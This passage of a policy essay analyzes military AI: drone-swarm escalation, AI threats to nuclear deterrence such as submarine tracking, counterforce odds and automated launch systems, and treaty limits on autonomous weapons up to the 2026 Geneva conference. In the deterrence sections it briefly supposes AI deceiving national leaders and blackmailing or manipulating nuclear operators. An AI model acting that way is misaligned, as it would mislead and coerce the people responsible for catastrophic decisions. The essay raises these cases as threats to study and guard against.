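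The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is less demanding. Its supporters promise to test military AI thoroughly, train its users against automation bias and be able to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. Horowitz counts sixty countries as supporters. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't provide for inspections, and neither China nor Russia had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It could make accidents less likely within its supporters' armed forces, but it doesn't set out a procedure for two rivals to follow when their swarms meet.

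### Distance and automatic pauses

Keeping swarms apart gives people time to think. The table shows how long different weapons would take to cross the gap between two forces.

| Distance apart | Drone at 150 km/h | Jet drone at 500 km/h | Missile at 1,200 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 48 seconds | 14 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 20 km | 8 minutes | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 1 minute |
| 100 km | 40 minutes | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |

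Altmann and Sauer estimate that people need a few minutes to consider a response. A gap of 20 kilometers would give them that long against slow drones but not against missiles, so the distance needed depends on the fastest weapon each side has nearby. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. Two swarms would leave enough time for a phone call if they stayed near their own coasts, but not if they were both in the middle of the strait.

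States have tried such distances with mixed results. In 1996, India and China agreed not to open fire within two kilometers of their disputed border. When their soldiers clashed there in June 2020, they fought with clubs and stones. At least 24 men died, but the fighting didn't spread. The agreement didn't prevent the clash, but it probably helped to limit it.

A 2018 agreement between North and South Korea banned drones within 10 to 15 kilometers of the line between them. In December 2022, North Korea sent five drones across that line, one of which reached the edge of the restricted airspace around the president's office in Seoul. South Korea responded by sending drones north, and the agreement had collapsed by mid-2024. Drones made the rule easy to break because no pilot's life was at risk, but the exchange also ended without casualties.

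The American navy refused fixed distances in the 1972 talks with the Soviet Union, partly because they would have limited where its ships could go. Altmann and Sauer think limits on encounters between swarms of autonomous weapons would likewise sacrifice too much military power for any capable state to accept. Their view seems right for a state that depends on operating close to its rival's coast, but less so for two neighbors that both fear a surprise attack across a land border.

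Rivals could copy the Chicago exchange's automatic pause by programming their swarms to stop after ten seconds of firing unless a person renewed the order. No rivals have tried this, and each side would have a strong incentive to cheat. Suppose two swarms of 100 drones can each destroy four enemy drones a second. A side that kept firing through a ten-second pause would reduce the other to 60 drones. In Lanchester's model of aimed fire, the cheater would then win with 80 drones left.

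A state can avoid this problem without relying on its rival by limiting its own swarm. It could let the swarm shoot at incoming drones but require a person's order before it attacked the ships or bases that launched them. A false alarm would then destroy some machines and, if Lin-Greenberg is right, leave the other government less inclined to retaliate. But a rival that knew about the restriction could launch wave after wave of drones from ships that the swarm would not attack. In the Taiwan Strait, the unmanned craft would be there to sink those ships, so a person would have to decide in time that the invasion had begun.

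## Can nuclear deterrence survive better sensors, swarms and missile defense?

Unmanned craft that can sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait could also hunt submarines, and some of China's submarines carry nuclear missiles. An American commander might be targeting only the submarines that threaten American ships. The Chinese government couldn't be sure of that, and might conclude that it was losing the weapons it needs to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

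### How a state could lose its power to retaliate

A disarming strike requires finding the weapons first. Missile submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive by moving and hiding, and Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how AI might expose both. Drones could circle for days over the areas where launchers operate, and software could combine their images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow each truck. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines heading out to patrol.

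The attacker then has to destroy all its targets at nearly the same moment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent AI to do this with billions of tiny autonomous drones, according to Goldstein and Salib (2025) in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. Goldstein and Salib write that if he is right, the first country with such AI would soon be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute from other countries or annex them.

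*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this outcome a "strategic monopoly". Possible routes to it include a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, and AI that locates every mobile launcher. AI deception might also leave a rival's leaders unable to tell what was happening, and a very good missile defense could stop whatever the rival managed to launch.

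Surviving missiles are also useless if nobody can order their launch. Goldstein and Salib note that only the American president can give that order, as far as the public knows, so an assassination by drone could delay retaliation until a successor took over. An attack on command systems might also start a nuclear war by mistake. *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2020) points out that some radars and command centers serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If a swarm destroyed one to win a conventional battle, the strike could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

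Much depends on how fast the technology improves. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040. The US Navy would still be taking delivery of submarines it designed in the 2010s and plans to keep in service into the 2080s.

### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, who developed a bargaining model of war, argues that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He spends much of his argument going through feared attacks and looking for a countermeasure to each.

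| What AI might do | How the threatened state could respond |
|---|---|
| Break into the command system | Disconnect it from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes |
| Blackmail or manipulate the people who run it | Fearon has no answer, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the top five problems |
| Find submarines in the open ocean | Move them to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal |
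| Find mobile launchers and bombers | Add decoys, keep bombers in the air and hide spare warheads |
| Stop nearly all missiles | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs into the enemy's country |

Fearon accepts that countermeasures to restore deterrence could be dangerous as well as expensive. A state that hid nuclear bombs in its rival's cities would have a secure way to retaliate, but thieves might find the bombs, or a local agent might set one off without orders.

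He also argues that some limits, including randomness, apply however intelligent a machine becomes. If a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in a private room, no computer outside can determine the result before the order goes out. A launcher crew could choose its roads in the same way. An enemy couldn't predict the route, but a drone overhead could still show which road the truck takes.

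The next limit on a disarming strike is its complexity. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to work as intended, and the attacker can't rehearse the strike against the real enemy. An air traffic system is also complex, but its operators can correct it after each failure, while the attacker gets only one attempt. Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success, because its simulations would rest on assumptions that nobody could check.

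Edward Geist of RAND goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), and Fearon largely endorses his claim. An attacker has to combine readings from many kinds of sensors into one picture of where the weapons are, a task known as sensor fusion. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that the attacker's version of this problem may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one. The defender can make it harder still with decoys and other deceptions. AI-made deception may therefore help the side that is hiding more than the side that is looking, although Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a threat to deterrence.

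Results about hard computing problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, whereas an attacker might settle for a very good guess. But even a very good guess may not be enough against decoys. Suppose a state builds ten decoys for each of its 60 launchers, and the attacker's software can tell a launcher from a decoy 99% of the time. The software would still have a 45% chance of dismissing at least one real launcher as a decoy.

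Fearon's reply is weaker if the defender has no time to respond. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a country with a large lead in AI could build military infrastructure so quickly and cheaply that its rivals' countermeasures would come too late. Within weeks, a government can build plywood decoys and order its trucks to move more often, but new submarines and missiles take years. The attacker also needs time to build and deploy its sensors and drones, and a force large enough to follow every launcher in a big country would be hard to hide. Fearon's case seems sound for rivals at similar levels of technology, but less certain if one falls several years behind.

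### The odds of destroying 60 launchers

Suppose a state has 60 hidden launchers and an attacker has the same chance, *p*, of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all 60 is *p*⁶⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive | Chance that three or fewer survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 0.2% | 14% |
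| 95% | 3 | 5% | 65% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 55% | 99.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 94% | Nearly 100% |

An attacker that almost always destroys any given launcher can still expect to miss one out of 60. Even a 95% chance of destroying each launcher is hard to achieve, because the attacker has to find the launcher, distinguish it from decoys, track it until the weapon arrives and then hit it. If these four steps are equally reliable, each must work 98.7% of the time to reach 95% overall, and 99.975% of the time to reach 99.9%.

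Mobile launchers are particularly hard to track, and Horowitz stresses that knowing where one was a few minutes ago isn't enough. A truck that drives at 40 kilometers an hour for 15 minutes could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of its last known position, an area of about 314 square kilometers. If a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometers, the attacker needs at least 12 warheads to cover that area. Roads would narrow the search. An armed drone already following the truck would avoid the problem, but it would have to survive in the enemy's airspace before the war began.

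The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but real failures often share a cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the victim has secretly changed how its launchers move, which would cut the attacker's chance of destroying each one to 50%. Otherwise, that chance is 99.9%. The average chance per launcher is still about 95%, but the chance of destroying all 60 is now 85% instead of 5%. There is also a 10% chance that about 30 survive.

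Shared failures can thus make a perfect strike more likely while making the worst outcome far worse. They are also very hard to measure. To be 95% confident that its weapons succeed at least 99.9% of the time, an attacker would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. Those tests would use its own trucks on its own roads, so they wouldn't show whether the enemy had changed its habits. This difficulty supports Fearon's point about untestable plans better than the low odds in the table do.

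However, an attacker may accept that a few launchers will survive. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale defines success as destroying almost all of a rival's launchers, so that the rest can't do unacceptable damage. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, three or fewer survive about two-thirds of the time. If each survivor fires one warhead and a missile defense stops 80% of them, a launcher has only a 1% chance of both surviving and getting its warhead through. The attacker then has a 55% chance of suffering no damage, the same as if it had no defense but a 99% chance of destroying each launcher.

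A 45% chance of losing at least one city should deter almost any government in peacetime. But if a leader is convinced that the other side is about to fire all 60 missiles, striking first might mean losing one or two cities instead of dozens. Fearon thinks a calculated attack out of the blue is unlikely, and that the greater risk comes from this kind of fear during a severe crisis.

Large nuclear powers are also harder targets than the example suggests. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. Russia and the United States have several thousand each and spread them among submarines, land-based missiles and bombers. An attacker that disarmed one rival would still have to worry about the others.

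### What can navies find and missile defenses stop?

No government has publicly shown that it can track all of a rival's missile submarines at once. The American navy followed many Soviet submarines during the Cold War, using seabed microphones and its own submarines, so submarines have never been certain to stay hidden. But the ocean is hard to search. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so an underwater drone that finds a submarine may be unable to report it quickly. A small drone also has limited power for sensors and propulsion, and it has to stay quiet to avoid being detected.

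Submarines are much easier to find in narrow passages. If each sensor can hear a submarine 5 kilometers away, a line of 110 could cover a gap of 1,100 kilometers. A week after passing the line, a submarine traveling at 10 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in an area of nearly 9 million square kilometers, which would take more than 110,000 sensors to cover. Horowitz therefore expects a transparent ocean to require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. China and Russia can also keep their submarines close to home, where their own forces can chase away drones and sensor ships.

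Bombers are easier to find. In June 2025, drones that Ukraine had smuggled into Russia struck aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials estimated that the attack hit about 20 planes and destroyed about half of them. Russia's submarines and land-based missiles were unharmed, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says that India also attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Neither attack came close to disarming its target. The two cases show that damage to part of a nuclear force need not lead to nuclear war, but they offer little reassurance because a single exception would be a catastrophe.

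Missile defense is far from perfect. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop intercontinental missiles, and they have hit their targets in a little over half of tests. If each interceptor has a 55% chance of success and misses are independent, firing four at a warhead would stop it 96% of the time. But 44 interceptors could then engage only 11 warheads, and decoys would use up some of the interceptors.

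In May 2025, President Trump announced Golden Dome, a much larger shield that would include interceptors in space, and put its cost at $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that the space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system that could stop only one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea. AI might improve tracking and lower manufacturing costs. Even so, a shield that stopped 99% of 1,550 warheads would let 15 or 16 through.

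Fearon expects attackers to keep finding ways around missile defenses. He suggests that American missile defense and the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead. Missile defenses could not stop Poseidon because it travels underwater. President Putin announced a successful test in October 2025, but outsiders disagree about how close it is to entering service.

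### Why fear can be enough

A government that believes its weapons are vulnerable may adopt dangerous launch procedures even if that belief is wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that nuclear powers in this position would take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Suppose, for example, that a warning system never misses a real attack but gives one false alarm every ten years. If leaders think the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, they should think an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If they come to believe that a rival can disarm them and raise their estimate to 1 in 10, they should think the same alarm has about a 50% chance of being real.

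On September 26, 1983, at a time of great fear in Moscow, the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites falsely reported one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov doubted the report, partly because ground radars had not confirmed it and he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's place might trust an AI system too much to question it. Developers would have to train such a system mostly on simulated attacks, because there are no records of real ones. If the simulations left out an unusual pattern of sunlight, the system might mistake it for a launch and report it with high confidence. He also thinks software that recognized a launch sooner could give leaders more time to check it. But a government afraid of losing its missiles may use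 the extra minutes to launch them.

Besides launching on warning, a state with a vulnerable force can let lower-ranking commanders launch if they lose contact with their leaders. An enemy then gains less by killing those leaders, but more people could start a nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib expect more governments to consider delegating launch authority and automating retaliation if AI makes it easier to attack their leaders.

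The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter in the 1980s. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it ever entered full service. In most accounts, the system looked for signs of a nuclear attack and tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order to attack. In this version, people still had a part in the launch, but the judgment that their leaders were dead was automated.

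Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die can wait to see whether a doubtful alarm is real. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an automated, AI-based response system because new missiles leave leaders so little time. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports that very few scholars agree with them. But according to Payne, recent experiments suggest that automation may also make a government's nuclear threats more believable, because people have less control over whether to carry them out.

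An automatic launch system has to work every day for decades. Goldstein and Salib describe one that would launch unless an operator regularly sent it a coded signal to stop. An hourly signal would have to get through 8,760 times a year. If each signal has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and one failure is enough to trigger a launch, the risk of an accidental launch is about 0.9% a year and 35% over 50 years. Engineers could reduce this risk by requiring several missed signals before a launch, but the longer delay would give an attacker more time to disable the system. A single fault, such as a bad software update, could also block every signal at once.

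In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that even if AI never undermines deterrence, it could still cause arms races, riskier launch procedures and shorter response times. These dangers remain even if governments find Fearon's technical argument plausible, because they can still prepare for the possibility that he is wrong.

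### Who takes the greatest risks with AI?

Horowitz mainly argues that the danger depends on how confident a state is that it can retaliate. A government that trusts its submarines can keep slow, well-understood procedures and wait until AI is shown to be reliable. A government that fears losing its weapons in the first hour has more reason to accept an unreliable system that acts quickly. Horowitz names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as countries that might be tempted to automate.

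Horowitz contrasts Russian and American plans. Russia has worked on Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed nuclear bombers without crews. The head of the American bomber and missile forces said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weak, and is therefore more willing to take risks with them.

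The evidence for this is thin, as Horowitz admits. He also offers a second explanation: autocrats distrust their own soldiers and may prefer machines that cannot disobey. Russia fits both explanations, so its behavior can't show which one matters more. The United States also doesn't fit his theory well. It probably has the most secure submarine force in the world, yet it keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning.

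If Horowitz is right, efforts to find a rival's submarines can make the searcher less safe, because each success gives the rival a stronger reason to automate its warning systems or delegate launch authority. Uncrewed nuclear-armed drones could then be stabilizing, since a country with only a few submarines might feel more secure if it had drones that stayed at sea for years. But it would have to trust them with nuclear weapons throughout.

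### Wars that nuclear weapons do not deter

A secure nuclear force prevents some wars but not others. To explain the difference, Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. War between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the side that cares more about the outcome may win.

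North Korea shows how much nuclear weapons can protect a weak country. Its population is less than half of South Korea's and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny. It would be almost helpless against a determined great power without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, but its nuclear weapons allow it to deter an invasion. The United States has a vastly larger arsenal, yet this has not given it any noticeable power to make North Korea disarm. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

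Goldstein and Salib accept this for attacks on a nuclear power's own territory, but note that many wars are fought over something that matters less to it. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to risk American cities over Ukraine would not have been believable. They doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea either. In such conflicts, the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win. A country that led in AI might therefore fight more wars against its rivals' partners, even if it never dared to attack the rivals directly.

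A nuclear power could respond by making smaller nuclear threats. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to put more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes in regional wars. In Fearon's terms, these options would let the United States make a small bid when its interests don't justify a large one. The change might deter a regional attack, but it also gives leaders more ways to start a nuclear war they may be unable to keep small.

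The same plans could make a disarming strike less central to American strategy. According to an NBC News report cited by the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon will put less emphasis on being able to destroy or intercept an enemy's nuclear forces. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither would be able to "absolutely dominate". Supporters of a larger arsenal object that a country's threats to use tactical weapons are believable only if it would also win at higher levels of escalation. If Colby's view lasts, China will have less reason to fear for its missiles, though it will also take Golden Dome into account.

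### After New START

A state that fears a disarming strike can build more weapons, and since New START expired on February 5, 2026, no treaty has limited how many the United States and Russia can deploy. The treaty, which took effect in 2011, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Its expiry left the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century (Associated Press, 2026).

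Russia had offered in September 2025 to respect the limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. It wanted a new treaty that also covered Russia's tactical weapons and addressed China's growing arsenal. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. China refused to join disarmament talks and said the United States and Russia should make cuts first.

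The United States and Russia can both grow their deployed forces quickly by adding warheads to missiles they already have. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned Congress that Russia could do this faster. More warheads on each missile would increase the advantage of striking first. Better sensors make that advantage more worrying, because a state that can find mobile launchers could use the extra warheads to attack them.

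On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement included no steps toward limiting arsenals. Xi's own statement, though, left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. That may be a sign of flexibility, or just an omission. An editorial in the same magazine, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls the result "woefully insufficient" and proposes that the three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate.

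Governments have found it easier to agree that people should control nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed to this in 2022, and in November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Russia is not on Horowitz's list of countries that have made such statements. Horowitz wants more of these statements, but expects the states least sure of their ability to retaliate to be the least willing to sign. Those states also have the most reason to build something like Perimeter.

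The Biden–Xi statement is not a treaty and has no inspections. It also leaves both countries free to use AI to find submarines, analyze warnings and suggest responses. In 2022 the United States made a broader pledge to keep a human role in every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. But a president with ten minutes to respond would still have little chance to check the software's output.

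## Can automated weapons be limited by agreement, and could cheating be caught?

Biden and Xi's agreement to leave nuclear decisions to people did not require either country to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Other agreements limit how many weapons each side may own, ban a type of weapon or a way of using it, or restrict where a state may place its forces and what it may attack. Inspectors can check a limit on numbers by counting, but to check a ban they must recognize the banned weapon, and a banned autonomous drone may differ from a legal drone only in its software.

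### Ceilings on battleships and tanks

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended an expensive race to build battleships. At the opening of the conference that produced it, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 large warships, including some still under construction. The treaty capped the total tonnage of the five largest navies.

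| | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty also stopped most battleship construction for ten years and limited later battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It limited cruisers, which are smaller warships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but didn't cap their number. All five navies were soon building cruisers of about that size, and several Japanese and Italian ones secretly exceeded the weight limit by a tenth or more. In 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to cap their cruisers too, but France and Italy refused.

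By 1934, Japan wanted a navy equal to those of the two larger naval powers. They refused, so Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. In 1937, it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, set equal ceilings on the weapons each alliance could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. It also prevented any one country from owning much more than a third of the total. Altmann and Sauer note that the treaty's preamble includes the aim of eliminating the ability to launch a surprise attack.

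| | Ceiling for each alliance | Ceiling for any one country |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Members exchanged lists of their equipment every year and admitted inspectors at short notice. By late 1995, they had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the ceilings didn't apply.

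The treaty also limited ground forces on the northern and southern edges of the area, so that Moscow couldn't just move its tanks from Germany to the borders of Norway and Turkey. Russia exceeded the southern limits during its first war in Chechnya, and in 1996 the other members agreed to loosen them.

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and most of its members later joined NATO, so equal ceilings for two blocs no longer made sense. NATO governments refused to ratify an updated treaty until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped sharing data and admitting inspectors in December 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023.

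Each treaty worked for roughly 14 years. Japan and Russia left openly once they no longer liked the terms, and secret cheating caused neither collapse. Better inspections would not have kept them in, although the notice Japan gave let its rivals prepare.

### Could anyone count drones?

Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign spies could watch, so each government could check on the others' battleships without asking to inspect them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this explains why the great powers managed to limit their largest warships between the world wars but not their armies or air forces.

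Small drones are much easier to hide and replace. In March 2025, Ukraine's defense ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year, or more than 12,000 a day. At that rate, a country limited to 100,000 drones could double its stock in about eight days. If each drone came in a 24-liter box, the extra 100,000 would fit into about 36 large shipping containers.

Civilian drones make counting harder still. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), examined 24 military technologies and found that two features affect the chances of an agreement: how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors will see many other things as well.

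| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects | Warships and aircraft: possible if monitoring doesn't reveal too much |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear technology: possible with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Inspectors who visited a civilian drone factory to check that it wasn't secretly building armed drones would also learn how much it could produce in a war, which would help an enemy decide whether to bomb it. They might also pick up trade secrets about its power systems.

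A ceiling could still cover the largest machines. The CFE Treaty's definition of a combat aircraft doesn't mention a pilot, so it could have applied to an armed drone the size of a small plane. Uncrewed warships need harbors, where satellites can count them. But such a ceiling would leave out the small drones that have done much of the damage in Ukraine. States would probably then spend more on whatever the ceiling didn't cover, as they did with cruisers in the 1920s.

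### Limits on places and targets

The Washington treaty's limits on fortifying Pacific islands were fairly easy to check because naval bases do not move. A rule that kept small drones 50 kilometers from a border would be much harder to check because ordinary trucks can carry them, as they carried the drones that attacked Russia's bombers in June 2025.

A rule about targets avoids this difficulty because it doesn't matter where the weapons are. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, including during several crises.

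Altmann and Sauer consider a similar agreement in which the leading military powers would bar autonomous weapons from attacking certain targets, such as nuclear weapons. They think no state with autonomous weapons would accept it, because it would have to give up too much military power. That seems too pessimistic if the rule covered only nuclear forces. A government that isn't planning a disarming strike would give up little by promising not to send swarms against a rival's missile launchers. The promise would be harder to keep at sea, where a drone might mistake a missile submarine for one that hunts ships.

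Such a promise also couldn't reassure a government that already feared a disarming strike, because a drone that can legally attack a fuel depot can also attack a missile launcher. The government might not detect a violation until the attack had begun.

### The case for a ban and the case against it

Supporters of a ban make both humanitarian and strategic arguments. In an August 2026 paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that people who use an autonomous weapon will probably not know whom or what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC argues that this endangers civilians, makes the laws of war hard to follow and in effect leaves life-and-death decisions to machines. Euronews' *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Pope Leo XIV also urged governments to adopt stricter rules.

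Altmann and Sauer worry most that rival swarms could start a war before people can intervene. They would ban attacks without human control but leave the underlying technology legal, much as a 1995 agreement bans lasers designed to blind people without banning other lasers. They consider a voluntary code of conduct inadequate because it might improve compliance with the laws of war but would do nothing to prevent a runaway fight between swarms. They also doubt that a temporary halt to development would last, because it would be easy to break.

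The United States prefers voluntary standards to a treaty. Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that any new rules must respect states' defense interests. Existing law does apply to these weapons, because it requires commanders to spare civilians whatever weapon they use. But that requirement doesn't address Altmann and Sauer's concern, because two swarms could start a war without hitting any civilians.

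There are also military reasons to oppose a ban. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* points out that autonomous weapons can work without a radio link, make up for a shortage of soldiers and, if they are cheap, cost little to lose. Under a strict ban, a drone that lost contact with its operator would have to abandon its attack, so the ban would help whichever side was better at jamming.

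A ban would probably include exceptions for defense. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) would allow automatic systems that protect people from incoming missiles and shells when human reactions are too slow. A person would have to supervise the weapon, and it would have to wait for a human decision for as long as it safely could. Under this exception, a ship's Phalanx gun would be legal, but a swarm that automatically defended other uncrewed machines might not be.

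A ban can also be nearly meaningless if it defines autonomous weapons too narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, China considered autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they had several features, including operating without any human intervention and being impossible to stop once launched. A manufacturer could avoid that definition by adding an off switch.

Past limits on weapons have a mixed record. *AI and Arms Control* finds that the ban on blinding lasers has worked well so far, but that attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities did not restrain countries for long. The submarine rules required a crew to get a merchant ship's sailors to safety before sinking it, which usually meant surfacing, where the submarine was easy to destroy. Germany abandoned the rules soon after war began in 1939, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the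 attack on Pearl Harbor.

Few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, but a submarine that had to surface lost its main advantage. A rule that a person must approve every attack would likewise take away much of the speed that makes armies want autonomous weapons. The rule might survive in peacetime and in wars against weak opponents, but armies would be under great pressure to break it in a war between equals.

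### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty to which governments added the laser ban, met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. An expert group had already done much of the preparation. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains the group's provisionally agreed description of these weapons, which is close to the usual definition. According to a UN transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026.

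Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding agreement, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They wanted states to negotiate it within a year, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one by the middle of the UN conference, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

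The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States and Russia were among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference instead instructed the expert group to "elaborate" an international agreement during 2027 and 2028. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Governments won't decide whether the agreement should be legally binding until it has been drafted.

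The Swiss government called the outcome a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The group has made modest progress. Its previous mandate, set out in UN (2025), was only to formulate the "elements of an instrument", and now it is to draft the agreement itself. But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so the United States or Russia could insist that the agreement be voluntary.

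Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make such weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the largest armed forces. Its members might also leave. In 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which was free to use landmines.

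### Why inspectors could miss an autonomous weapon

The easiest ban to check would cover all armed vehicles without a crew, because inspectors could look for machines that had weapons but no room for a person. But according to Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, about 40 countries already own armed drones and won't give them up soon. He therefore proposes a ban that would still allow remotely controlled weapons.

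Under a ban on autonomous weapons, a legal and an illegal weapon could be the same machine with different settings. Altmann and Sauer note that the difference might be a single checkbox on a screen. No army would let a rival examine its weapons software. Even if one did, that army could switch the autonomous mode back on minutes after the inspectors left.

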